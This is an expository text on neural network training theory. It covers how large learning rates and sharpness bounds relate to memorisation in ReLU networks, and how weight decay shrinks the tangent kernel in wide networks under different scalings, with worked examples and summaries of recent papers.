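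When the network fits the data exactly, the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian are those of the tangent kernel matrix divided by n. In the kernel regime this matrix barely changes during training, so every learning rate below the stability limit leads to the same kernel solution, and any larger one makes the linear model diverge. A large learning rate can therefore affect which function the network learns only if the features change.

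### From sharpness to a weighted norm

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that low sharpness limits a version of the variation norm. If a network fits the data exactly, its sharpness is at least the squared length of the average gradient ∇f(xᵢ) over the training points. The output bias adds 1 to this squared length, because the derivative of f with respect to the bias is always 1.

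Now take a neuron that is active on a fraction p of the training points. Let s be the average distance of those points from its boundary, and c their mean. The derivative with respect to a averages p|w|s, and the derivatives with respect to w and b average to a vector of length p|a|√(1 + |c|²). The sum of two squares is at least twice the product, so

sharpness ≥ 1 + 2 Σₖ |aₖ||wₖ|gₖ, with g = p²·s·√(1 + |c|²).

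Weight decay leads to |a||w| by the same inequality, but here each neuron carries a factor g that depends on the data. If the fit is not exact, the errors can lower the bound by at most 2(R + 1)√(2L), where R is the largest input length. Combining this with the stability limit gives

Σₖ |aₖ||wₖ|gₖ ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L).

The left side is the weighted variation norm, which becomes the plain variation norm when every g is 1. The full definition uses the smaller of the g values for the two sides of a boundary, because ReLUs that activate on opposite sides of the same boundary differ only by a linear function, which the norm does not penalize. At zero training loss the right side is 2 for η = 0.4 and 0.61 for η = 0.9. For η above 2 it is negative, so no exact fit is stable.

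Weighted norms of this kind come from approximation theory. In *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks*, DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2023) allow neurons near the edge of a bounded domain to have larger coefficients and show that finite networks still approximate the resulting functions at the usual rate. Learning such functions from noisy samples is a separate problem.

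### A neuron for a single data point

Because of the factor p², a neuron that is active on few points adds little to the weighted norm. Suppose the training set has n distinct inputs of length one, with labels of 1 or −1. A neuron can point at one of these inputs and have its boundary a distance δ short of it, with δ small enough that no other training point activates the neuron. To output a label of 1, the neuron needs |a||w| = 1/δ, which is its weight decay penalty. For the weighted norm, p = 1/n, s = δ and |c| = 1, so its contribution is (1/δ)·√2·δ/n² = √2/n². The distance δ cancels, so a narrower neuron needs larger weights but does not increase the weighted norm.

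With 1,000 random inputs on the sphere in 100 dimensions, δ = 0.5 very probably works for every point. A network with one neuron per point then fits any labels, including pure noise. Its variation norm is 2,000 and its weighted norm is 0.0014. If the network has no output bias and each neuron's two layers are suitably scaled, the sharpness is about 0.003, so gradient descent could stay at this solution with any learning rate up to about 700.

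Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, prove that for any n distinct inputs on the unit sphere and labels of size at most D, some network with at most n neurons fits the data with a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. The 1 in this bound comes from the output bias.

Weight decay treats the same neuron very differently. If the neuron outputs z at its point, where the label is 1, its part of the objective is

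(1 − z)²/(2n) + λz/δ,

which is smallest at z = 1 − λn/δ, or at zero if that is negative. In the example, any λ above 0.0005 removes the neuron. A neuron with the same |a||w| that helped 500 points equally would survive a penalty 500 times as large. Weight decay thus compares the size of a neuron with the number of points it serves, whereas the sharpness limit hardly restricts a neuron that serves only one.

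Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, makes a similar comparison on the XOR task, where the inputs are vectors of random signs and the label is x₁x₂. One network memorises the training set, with a neuron for each training point. The other uses four neurons, one for each combination of x₁ and x₂, and classifies every input correctly. At equal scale, the two Hessians have the same trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. With input dimension d = 100, n = 1,000 training points and hidden weights of ±1, the trace is 102 for both, but the squared weight norm, including biases, is 9.9 million for the memorising network and 16 for the other.

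The memorising network is less sharp than the correct four-neuron network. The memorising network spreads its trace evenly over 1,000 directions, so its sharpness is about 0.1. The four-neuron network has a sharpness of at least 1, because each of its neurons responds to hundreds of points. A learning rate of 10 would therefore be stable at the memorising solution and unstable at the correct one.

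### More room for such neurons in high dimensions

Points on a sphere are easy to isolate because each lies at the edge of the data. Liang, Qiao and colleagues work mainly with inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius one, where many points lie in the interior. For a boundary at distance t from the centre, g is of order (1 − t)^(d+2), so it falls steeply towards the surface, and faster in higher dimensions. More of the ball's volume also lies near the surface as the dimension grows. In ten dimensions, 65% of it is within a tenth of the radius from the surface.

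Suppose a neuron is active only on a cap beyond distance 1 − ε² from the centre and rises to 1 at the surface. Its coefficient is 1/ε², and its weighted norm is of order ε^(2d+2). The surface has room for about ε^(−(d−1)) non-overlapping caps. Ignoring constants, d = 10 and ε = 0.5 give 512 neurons with a total weighted norm of about 0.0001 and a plain variation norm of about 2,000. Because the weighted norm is so small, the neurons in a stable network can have any combination of signs.

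These functions are hard to learn because only the few points inside a cap carry information about its sign. A cap holds about ε^(d+1) of the data. If ε is so small that a cap contains too few noisy points to determine its sign, no method can do much better than guess. All the caps together fill about ε² of the ball, which gives an error of order (σ²/n)^(2/(d+1)), where σ² is the variance of the noise.

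Liang, Qiao and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound of order n^(−2/(d+1)) on the gap between training and test error over all stable solutions. They obtain their upper bound, n^(−1/(2d+2)), by splitting the ball into an interior and an outer shell. In the interior, g has a positive minimum, so the weighted norm controls the plain one. In the outer shell, they bound the error by its largest possible value. For low-norm solutions, they quote a rate of n^(−1/4), which does not depend on d. The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve each bound.

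| Input dimension | Stable solutions, lower bound | Stable solutions, upper bound | Low-norm solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 4,096 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 4.2 million | 16 |
| 20 | about 1,450 | 4.4 trillion | 16 |

Flat solutions generalise, since the upper bound tends to zero as n grows, but the guarantee is very weak in high dimensions. The upper and lower bounds are far apart, so the true rate is uncertain. The lower bound falls more slowly than n^(−1/4) only in eight or more dimensions.

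The exponential separation that Liang, Qiao and colleagues describe between flat and low-norm solutions is a separation between guarantees. The lower bound on the gap concerns the worst network that satisfies the sharpness limit, a network that gradient descent may never reach. A related lower bound, on estimating an unknown function from noisy data, concerns the hardest targets of small weighted norm. Those targets have a very large plain variation norm, so weight decay would have no advantage on them.

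### What trained networks do

Experiments suggest that gradient descent does find such solutions. Liang, Qiao and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 neurons on 512 points in ten dimensions. The target was linear, f(x) = u·x with |u| = 1, and the noise had variance 1. With η = 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness oscillated around 2/η ≈ 2.2. Neurons were eventually active on at most about 10% of the data but kept large weights, which they call neural shattering. The mean squared error, evidently measured against the noiseless target, was 1.105, about the variance of the noise, so the network had largely memorised the noise. With η = 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, all the neurons stayed active and the error was 0.055.

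The task suits weight decay. The target has a variance of only 1/12 on this ball, so always predicting zero would give an error of 0.083, and ordinary linear regression should reach about 0.02. The network with weight decay succeeded mostly by not fitting the noise. The two runs differ in both learning rate and weight decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

In five dimensions and without weight decay, Liang, Qiao and colleagues raised the learning rate while holding the product of learning rate and training steps fixed. More neurons became active on only a few points, and the remaining neurons grew larger weights. This suggests that the large learning rate itself pushes neurons to activate on fewer points, because doing so lowers the sharpness while preserving the fit. In a controlled experiment, Kwag and colleagues also saw rarely active neurons with large weights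 fit a small group of outliers.

The effect of dimension also showed up in training. With η = 0.2 and no weight decay, the error in five dimensions fell roughly as n^(−0.1), so doubling the data reduced it by only about 7%. With η = 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, the error fell faster than n^(−0.5) in every dimension from one to five. These runs used between 32 and 512 points, with five repetitions per setting.

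### Inputs that are hard to isolate

A large learning rate regularises more strongly when no neuron can activate on only a few data points. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues study inputs that lie on several m-dimensional balls inside a d-dimensional space. Within one ball, only the part of a neuron's weight vector that lies in the ball's subspace affects the activation. On a line, for example, each neuron splits the points at a single place, and a split away from the ends leaves many points on both sides. Their upper bound on the generalisation gap is of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), so the exponent depends on m instead of d, although the constants may still depend on d.

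An experiment tested this in 50 dimensions with noise of variance 1, using the same training procedure for two kinds of input. On a uniform sphere, the error against the noiseless target was 1.02, and most neurons were active on less than 10% of the data. On a union of 20 lines, the error was 0.07, and many neurons were active on 10% to 40% of the data. Networks also took far longer to memorise handwritten digits than Gaussian inputs.

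The guarantee also depends on whether the hidden neurons have biases. Without biases, every boundary passes through the centre of the sphere, so a neuron is active on about half of a uniform sample. Isolating a point requires a bias that moves the boundary to the edge of the data. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues note that the guarantee for networks without biases improves to roughly n^(−1/4), even on the sphere.

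### Large steps together with weight decay

The theorems cover two-layer networks trained by plain gradient descent on the squared loss, for particular input distributions. Liang, Qiao and colleagues leave deeper networks and adaptive optimisers such as Adam to future work. Flatness can also slow training for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) show in *Flatland* that with K classes and the squared loss, the output biases alone keep the sharpness at or above 2/K, the counterpart of the 1 in the bounds above. In some of their runs, gradient descent with the largest usable steps reached this floor early and then barely reduced the training loss for many iterations.

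Practitioners usually combine large learning rates with weight decay, and the effects do not simply add. Near a minimum, decay of strength λ adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so at learning rate η the sharpness of the unpenalised loss should settle at 2/η − λ. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected ReLU network with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, and the sharpness settled near 80, below the 99.98 given by this formula.

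They attribute the difference to weight decay pulling on the whole weight vector. Where larger weights mean higher sharpness, shrinking them counteracts the usual rise in sharpness to 2/η during training. Above a critical strength of decay, the sharpness settles well below 2/η, but the loss and the sharpness keep oscillating as they do at the edge of stability. Sharpness far below 2/η therefore does not show that the learning rate has stopped constraining the network. In convolutional networks, however, decay mainly damped the oscillations and left the sharpness near 2/η.

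## Weight decay in an infinitely wide network

Weight decay shrinks the whole weight vector, which conflicts with the kernel regime, where no weight moves far. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) proves that without a penalty on the weights, and under conditions on the loss, the weight vector of a wide enough network stays within a fixed distance of its starting point throughout training, with high probability. Weight decay alone multiplies every weight by exp(−λt) after time t, whatever the width. With 10,000 neurons, 100 inputs and standard normal starting weights, the weight vector has about a million entries and a length of about 1,000. Shrinking it by a tenth moves it a distance of about 100, and this distance grows with the square root of the width.

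Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization*, showed that in the limit of infinite width, weight decay shrinks the tangent kernel exponentially during training without changing its shape. With the squared loss, the learned function eventually shrinks to zero as well.

### How the kernel shrinks

The derivation rests on homogeneity. A network is k-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᵏ. A two-layer ReLU network without biases has k = 2, and so does one whose hidden biases decay together with the weights. For k = 2, differentiating f(x; cθ) = c²f(x; θ) with respect to c at c = 1 gives

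θ·∇f(x) = 2f(x),

and differentiating this with respect to θ gives

∇²f(x)θ = ∇f(x),

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. Gradient flow with decay follows dθ/dt = −Σᵢ eᵢ∇f(xᵢ) − λθ, where eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Taking the inner product with ∇f(x), and using the first identity, gives the change in the output:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)eᵢ − 2λf(x).

Multiplying the same flow by ∇²f(x), and using the second identity, gives the change in the gradient ∇f(x). The decay term in it is −λ∇f(x). The kernel is a product of two gradients, so

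dK(x, x′)/dt = −2λK(x, x′) + T(x, x′) + T(x′, x),

with T(x, x′) = −Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(x′)·∇²f(x)∇f(xᵢ).

These equations hold at any width. The terms in T describe how the features respond to the errors. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) uses the same kernel equation for a two-layer ReLU network and argues that the error term can sustain the kernel along directions related to the labels, while decay removes it along other directions. It uses this effect to explain delayed generalisation, which a later section covers.

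In NTK scaling, T tends to zero as the width m grows. Each neuron contributes a product of three derivatives, each with a factor 1/√m, so its contribution has size m^(−3/2). At the start of training, the contributions have random signs because the output weights do, so the sum over m neurons is only of order 1/m.

The proof also has to show that T stays negligible as training continues. For this, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari assume a conjecture by Dyer and Gur-Ari about correlation functions, which are products of a network's derivatives averaged over the random starting weights. The conjecture gives a rule for how these averages scale with width, which implies that T and all its time derivatives at the start of training vanish in the infinite-width limit. Aitken and Gur-Ari proved the conjecture for polynomial activations, and experiments support it for common ones, but for ReLU the theorem still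 depends on the conjecture.

Without T, the kernel equation has the solution K(t) = exp(−2λt)K(0). For general k, the factor is exp(−2(k−1)λt). Every entry of the kernel matrix shrinks by the same factor, so its eigenvectors and the ratios between its eigenvalues never change. The kernel changes substantially, but this change does not depend on the labels.

The formula also covers networks that are not 2-homogeneous. A fully connected ReLU network with L layers of weights has k = L, so the kernels of deeper networks shrink faster. A linear model has k = 1, and its kernel stays constant. A network whose output does not depend on the scale of its weights has k = 0, and its kernel grows as exp(2λt), which acts like an exponentially increasing learning rate.

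### One data point

Consider a single training point with label 1, loss ½(f − 1)², an initial output of zero, a starting kernel of 1 and λ = 0.01. The equation for the output is

df/dt = e^(−0.02t)(1 − f) − 0.02f.

The data pull the network's output towards 1 with a strength that fades over time, while weight decay pulls it towards 0 with constant strength. A linear model has k = 1, so its kernel stays at 1 and its output settles at 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99. The network's output is almost identical at first, but it peaks at about 0.98 near t = 8 and then slowly falls.

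| Time t | Kernel K(t) | K/(K + 2λ) | Output of the network | Output of the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 196 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 220 | 0.012 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.0025 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

The third column is the ridge regression solution for the kernel at that moment. The output follows this solution closely while the kernel K is much larger than 2λ. Later the output lags behind, because it adjusts at a rate K + 2λ, which becomes too slow to keep up with the shrinking kernel.

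Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari solve the equation exactly for the squared loss. For k = 2, once the initial fitting is over, their solution depends on time only through the ratio u = K(t)/2λ:

f = u·eᵘ·E₁(u), where E₁(u) is the integral of e⁻ˢ/s from u to infinity.

The output is therefore 0.60 when the kernel has shrunk to 2λ, at t = ln(K(0)/2λ)/(2λ). This time is 196 for λ = 0.01 and about 3,100 for λ = 0.001. The time scale is 1/λ because decay takes that long to shrink the weights by a factor of e, and the logarithm corrects for the kernel's initial size.

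With more data points, each component of the output along an eigenvector of the starting kernel follows this equation separately, with its own eigenvalue. The two largest eigenvalues that Jacot and colleagues measured on MNIST were 0.0457 and 0.00108. With λ = 10⁻⁴ on the same scale, the second component falls to about 60% of its label at t ≈ 8,400, when the first is still at 98%. The first falls to 60% only at t ≈ 27,000. Since the first component is nearly a constant function, the network's output on the training data becomes almost constant before vanishing. The network roughly passes through the solutions of ridge regression with the starting kernel and a penalty of 2λ·exp(2λt), which grows without limit.

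### When accuracy peaks

One step of gradient descent advances time by η, so decay acts over about 1/(ηλ) steps. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found the same scale in experiments. With plain SGD, a network came within 0.5% of its best test accuracy after approximately c/(ηλ) steps, where the constant c depends on the data and the architecture. The networks included a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 512 MNIST digits, and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Across all the experiments, ηλ ranged over six orders of magnitude.

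The best accuracy hardly depended on λ as long as λ was small and training lasted for a time proportional to 1/λ. With a fixed number of steps, one value of λ was best, because with a smaller λ training ended before accuracy peaked. The scaling also gives a way to choose λ from a short run. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari trained a large residual network for two epochs with λ = 0.01 and found that accuracy peaked after about 0.66 epochs. Scaling this to a budget of 200 epochs suggests λ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. Values of λ predicted this way gave accuracy within 0.4% of that of a tuned λ, although the predicted and tuned values could differ by up to a factor of ten.

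The infinite-width equation explains part of this. In the one-point example, the output peaks near t = 8 for λ = 0.01 and near t = 12 for λ = 0.001, so the time of the peak does not scale as 1/λ, although the time of the later decline does. Real data have many components with small eigenvalues, and the network is still fitting those with eigenvalues close to λ at time 1/λ, when the kernel is fading. The training loss can then keep falling until about t = 1/λ and rise afterwards, as Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari expect. Their theorem describes outputs and kernels, however, and does not explain why test accuracy should peak at the same time.

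A simpler possible explanation is that decay adds λ to the curvature of the loss in every direction, so the flattest directions converge in a time of order 1/λ. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari consider this insufficient, because in some runs accuracy peaked and then declined well before training had converged.

The scaling failed in two of their test cases, and they attribute both failures to networks that were too narrow for the task. One was a fully connected network of width 64 on CIFAR-10. Its time to peak accuracy scaled as 1/λ only for λ above the best value, and stayed constant below that. The other was a standard residual network on ImageNet, where training longer did not make up for a smaller λ.

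They also compared the equation directly with a two-layer ReLU network of width 100,000, trained on even and odd MNIST digits with λ = 0.002. The theory matched the training loss until after the loss reached its minimum, but the network's output did not then decay to zero. This is a finite-width effect, which the next section examines.

### Regularised networks that stay close to the kernel

Two other results seem to contradict the finding that the kernel shrinks. *Regularization Matters: A Nonparametric Perspective on Overparametrized Neural Network* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a wide ReLU network trained with weight decay comes close to kernel ridge regression with the tangent kernel. *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2020) proves that a network trained with weight decay and noise stays close to its kernel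 description for all time. Both papers penalise the distance of the weights from zero, as Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari do, but the rest of the set-up differs.

| | Weights trained | Scaling | Time covered | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari | All | 1/√m, with fixed λ as m grows | Any fixed time | Shrinks exponentially |
| Hu, Wang and colleagues | Hidden layer only | 1/√m, with m polynomial in n | About 1/(ηλ) steps, up to logarithms | Nearly constant |
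| Chen and colleagues | All, with added noise | Infinite width, output multiplied by a large α, penalty divided by m | All time | Nearly constant |

Hu, Wang and colleagues fix the output weights at 1 or −1. The gradient of ReLU(w·x) with respect to w is x when the neuron is active and zero otherwise, so it depends on the direction of w but not its length, and shrinking w leaves the neuron's features unchanged. The network is 1-homogeneous in its trained weights, so the formula of Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari also predicts a constant kernel. In the one-point example, a network of this kind stays at 0.99. A ridge penalty normally corresponds to pulling the weights towards their starting values, but here the contribution of the starting weights to the output fades away, leaving the ridge solution.

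Weight decay is useful when the labels are noisy. Hu, Wang and colleagues show that if training runs too long without a penalty, the error in estimating the true function does not tend to zero as the number of samples n grows. With a suitable penalty, the squared error falls as n^(−d/(2d−1)), where d is the input dimension. This is the best possible rate for functions in the kernel's space.

Their theorem only holds up to a maximum training time, but they believe this limit is unnecessary. They conjecture that the network converges to the ridge solution if training continues forever, and they support this with an experiment in which test error stayed flat over 50,000 steps. In that experiment, they used a network with two hidden layers and a different optimiser, and they measured test error rather than the distance to the ridge solution.

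There are reasons to doubt the conjecture. Fitting the data moves each hidden weight vector by an amount of order 1/√m, while decay shrinks its random starting part exponentially. With standard normal starting weights and a width of 10,000, the two become comparable at a time of about 4.6/λ. From then on, the learned part can determine which inputs activate the neuron, and the kernel is no longer fixed. This estimate is consistent with the upper limit in the theorem, which grows with the logarithm of √m.

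The ridge solution also does not generally minimise the penalised objective. A network can represent c·ReLU(u·x), where c is positive and u has length one, by pointing every neuron with a positive output weight along u and setting the others to zero, with a total squared weight of 2c². The fixed kernel assigns this function an infinite norm in three or more dimensions. Given enough data from such a function, a network whose neurons have turned towards u has a lower objective value than the ridge solution. This does not show whether gradient descent finds such a network after the random weights have decayed.

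Chen and colleagues train both layers, so decay would shrink the kernel if nothing opposed it. Their algorithm adds Gaussian noise to every step, with a variance proportional to λ. Ignoring the data, each weight θ then follows

dθ = −λθ dt + √(2λ) dB,

where B is Brownian motion. The average of θ² changes at a rate of 2λ − 2λ⟨θ²⟩, which is zero when ⟨θ²⟩ = 1, the variance of the starting weights. Each weight gradually forgets its starting value, but the noise replaces exactly as much variance as decay removes, and the distribution of weights stays the same. The kernel is an average over this distribution, so it stays the same too.

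Decay and noise together amount to a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current distribution of weights is from the initial one. The penalty applies to the distribution as a whole, not to each weight separately. Because it penalises distance from initialisation, the algorithm is closer to the method of Hu, Li and Yu, who penalised each weight's distance from its starting value, than to ordinary weight decay.

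The data also affect the weights much more strongly than decay does in this set-up, because the data term in each weight's motion is multiplied by the large factor α and the decay term is not. The theorem shows that if α is large enough relative to the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel matrix, the training loss falls exponentially to a level of order λ²/α², and the divergence from the starting distribution stays of order 1/α². The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and a smooth, bounded activation such as the sigmoid, which excludes ReLU.

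The guarantee for new data has the same limitation as a fixed kernel. The error bound grows with the chi-squared divergence, a strict measure of distance, between the starting distribution and some distribution of neurons that represents the target. A distribution that puts all its neurons along a few directions has infinite chi-squared divergence from a Gaussian. The bound is therefore not useful for targets that have only such representations, which are the functions that weight decay favours.

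The match between noise and decay also matters. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) considers noise whose strength is not tied to λ in this way. In the kernel regime, the variance of the weights settles at 1/λ at long times, whatever it was at initialisation. The network still behaves like a kernel method, but the size of its kernel depends on the penalty.

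### Width and scaling

In NTK scaling, the function disappears because of the penalised objective, not because training fails. With the factor 1/√m in front of the sum, a neuron contributes |a||w|/√m to the variation norm and adds at least λ|a||w| to the penalty. The minimum penalty for representing a function is therefore λ√m times its variation norm, so at a fixed λ the penalty grows with the width.

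In the one-point problem, with the input at 1 and no bias, the best network's output f minimises ½(1 − f)² + λ√m·|f|. The solution is f = 1 − λ√m, or zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.01, the best output is 0.9 for 100 neurons, 0.5 for 2,500 and zero for 10,000 or more. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari find the same threshold for linear networks with one hidden layer, where the solution stays non-zero in the limit only if λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

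A different factor in front of the sum removes the dependence on width. Bordelon and Pehlevan study networks of the form

f(x) = (1/(γ₀m)) Σₖ aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x),

here written for two layers, and speed up the data gradient by γ₀²m so that the output changes at a reasonable rate. With γ₀ fixed, this is the mean-field scaling, whose extension to deeper networks is called the maximal-update scaling. Setting γ₀ = 1/√m gives back the NTK scaling. In these units the penalty on the function is λ/γ₀ times the variation norm, and the width has dropped out.

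The one-point problem then has the solution f = 1 − λ/γ₀, or zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.01, the output is 0.99 for γ₀ = 1, 0.5 for γ₀ = 0.02, and zero for γ₀ at or below 0.01. These values are the same at any width, including infinite width. Weight decay reduces the output to zero when γ₀ is no larger than λ, and increasing the width causes this only if the scaling makes γ₀ shrink.

Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the training dynamics for general data at infinite width. The input to each hidden neuron is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the random initial weights and decays as exp(−λt). The second is proportional to γ₀ and sums the past gradient updates, discounting older ones at the same exponential rate. When γ₀ = 0, the second part is zero, so the kernel and the output decay to zero. When γ₀ is positive, the updates build new features as the random ones disappear, and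 training can converge to a non-zero function if γ₀ is large enough for the chosen λ. The theory covers twice-differentiable activations, but they also show an example in which it describes a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay.

The final function has a familiar form. Once training has stopped, the output equation at the beginning of this section gives 2λf(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)). Solving for the values on the training points and substituting them back gives

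f(x) = K(x, X)(K + 2λI)⁻¹y,

which is kernel ridge regression with the tangent kernel at the end of training. Since the derivation uses only homogeneity, it applies to any stationary point at any width. In the one-point problem with γ₀ = 1, the final kernel is 1.98, and 1.98/(1.98 + 0.02) is 0.99, as it should be. But the formula does not turn the network into a fixed-kernel method. The final kernel depends on the labels, and one has to train the network, or solve equations of comparable difficulty, to find it.

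Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, tested the formula on a network with 5,000 hidden units, trained on 300 images from two classes of CIFAR-10. Ridge regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's predictions on test images when the network was trained with weight decay, but not when it was trained without it. Without decay, the network's output depends on how its kernel changed during training. Decay gradually removes this dependence until only the final kernel matters.

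The outcome also depends on the order of the limits. The standard kernel result keeps the training time fixed while the width grows, so weight decay with a small λ has little time to act. Lauditi and colleagues take the width to infinity first and then the time, with γ₀ fixed, and obtain the adapted kernel. For training with noise, they also reverse the order and obtain a different adapted kernel. Bordelon and Pehlevan describe the relationship between the two orders as an open problem.

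### Do lazy networks learn features in aggregate?

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the claim that features are static in infinitely wide networks with NTK scaling and no weight decay. They argue that although each neuron hardly moves, a whole layer moves appreciably. In their ReLU networks with two hidden layers, trained on text, the last hidden layer moved an average distance of 4.9 from its initial values at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at a width of 30,000. They also prove that the inner product between two inputs' hidden representations changes during training.

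The argument that many tiny movements add up is correct, as Jacot and colleagues had already pointed out, but it does not imply that the features adapt to the task. A layer with m neurons has a norm of order √m, so a movement of order one changes it by a fraction of about 1/√m, or 1% at a width of 10,000. The output depends on the inner product of two representations divided by m, which changes by a similarly small amount. The undivided inner product can vary throughout training while the tangent kernel stays practically fixed.

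The theorem also concerns a different limit, in which the last hidden layer keeps a finite width while the others become infinitely wide. St-Arnaud and colleagues acknowledge that this is the crucial difference from earlier work, and they accept that the hidden features of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer stay random and fixed. In the experiment, the largest movement of any single neuron rose from 0.096 to 0.138 as the width tripled. Kernel theory predicts a fall by a factor of about √3, so it is unclear how closely these networks followed the kernel regime.

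Weight decay is a more practical test of whether the movements amount to features. In NTK scaling, a small change in a neuron's output weight affects the output only because the neuron's large random hidden weights multiply it. The effect of a small change in the hidden weights likewise depends on the large random output weight. When decay shrinks the random weights, the function disappears with them, as in the one-point example. In mean-field scaling, a neuron's learned hidden and output weights multiply each other, so if the decay is not too strong, the function survives after the random initialisation has decayed away.

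## Four data points and two hundred neurons

The infinite-width results leave open what happens in an ordinary network that starts near the kernel regime and trains for long enough that decay removes its random weights. Xu and colleagues followed such a network on a problem small enough to check by hand. The inputs are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, with labels 2/15, 0, 0 and 2/15. The labels come from the target

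f*(x) = 0.2 ReLU(x − 1/3) + 0.2 ReLU(−x − 1/3),

which is zero in the middle and rises with slope 0.2 on either side.

The network has 200 neurons and no factor in front of the sum. All weights and biases start as independent normal random variables with standard deviation 200^(−0.4) ≈ 0.12. The initial output is typically about 0.2 in magnitude at x = ±1, larger than any label. Training takes 80,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻³, and the decay also applies to the biases. The loss is the mean squared error without the factor ½. Ten steps make one unit of training time, so a time of 1/λ is 10,000 steps.

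### How a neuron grows and turns

For one-dimensional inputs, a neuron's weight and bias form a vector in the plane with length r and angle θ, so w = r cos θ and b = r sin θ. The neuron computes a·r·φ(x; θ), where φ(x; θ) = ReLU(x cos θ + sin θ). The angle determines the position of the kink, x = −tan θ, and the side on which the neuron is active. When the penalty includes the biases, the neuron contributes its amplitude, A = |a|r, to the penalty.

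With eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the errors, the data act on a neuron only through the function

q(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ φ(xᵢ; θ),

which measures how strongly the errors correlate with the output of a neuron at angle θ. Xu and colleagues call it the residual correlation field. The derivatives of the loss with respect to a, r and θ are 2rq, 2aq and 2ar·q′(θ). Changing the angle by a small amount moves the weight vector r times as far, so gradient flow divides the last derivative by r². The result is

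da/dt = −2rq − λa,
dr/dt = −2aq − λr,
dθ/dt = −2(a/r)·q′(θ).

λ does not appear in the third equation, so decay can turn a neuron only by changing the errors or the ratio a/r. The turning speed depends on that ratio but not on the neuron's overall size.

If we multiply the first equation by 2a and the second by 2r and subtract, the data terms cancel:

d(a² − r²)/dt = −2λ(a² − r²).

Any imbalance between the layers therefore decays as exp(−2λt), regardless of the data. For a balanced neuron with a positive output weight, the amplitude follows dA/dt = −2A(λ + 2q), so the neuron shrinks when q is above −λ/2 and grows when q is below it. A negative output weight reverses the sign of q.

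A neuron that is inactive on all four inputs receives no gradient from the data. A quarter of all angles produce such neurons, so about 50 of the 200 start out inactive. Weight decay shrinks them exponentially without changing their direction.

### The error that decay maintains

The first section gave the errors at which training settles if the kernel stays fixed. With the loss used here they are

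e = −λ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where K is the tangent kernel matrix divided by n. The errors do not reach zero because decay keeps pulling the outputs down, and the data counteract this only in proportion to the error.

Averaged over random starting weights, the kernel in this experiment has eigenvalues of about 2.9, 1.4, 0.16 and 0.05, all far above λ. The formula gives errors of about −0.0004 at x = ±1 and +0.0004 at x = ±1/3. These errors are tiny compared with the labels, but nothing else can turn the neurons once the network has fitted the data.

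When K is much larger than λ, the errors are approximately −λK⁻¹y, so halving the kernel doubles them. Decay shrinks the weights and hence the kernel, so the errors grow, and the field q grows with them.

### Three stages

Xu and colleagues divide the run into three stages. The fourth column of the table follows from the exponential law for a² − r².

| Stage | Steps | Time in units of 1/λ | Imbalance a² − r² left at the end | Main change |
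|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 0 to 447 | 0 to 0.045 | 91% | The training loss falls to its minimum |
| Compression | 447 to about 16,000 | 0.045 to 1.6 | 4% | Amplitudes shrink and the field deepens |
| Condensation | 16,000 to 80,000 | 1.6 to 8 | about 0.00001% | Neurons turn towards a few common directions |

During fitting, the network behaves much like a kernel method. The neurons' angles stay widely spread, and the measured eigenvalues of the kernel change comparatively little. Xu and colleagues also prove that the relative change in the kernel during this stage vanishes as the width m grows, but their bound is too loose to be informative at 200 neurons. For these starting weights, it is of order (ln m)^1.5/m^0.2. If we ignore constants, that is about 4 at m = 200 and falls below 1 only at a width of about 20 billion. The evidence that the kernel changes little in this network therefore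 comes from the measured eigenvalues.

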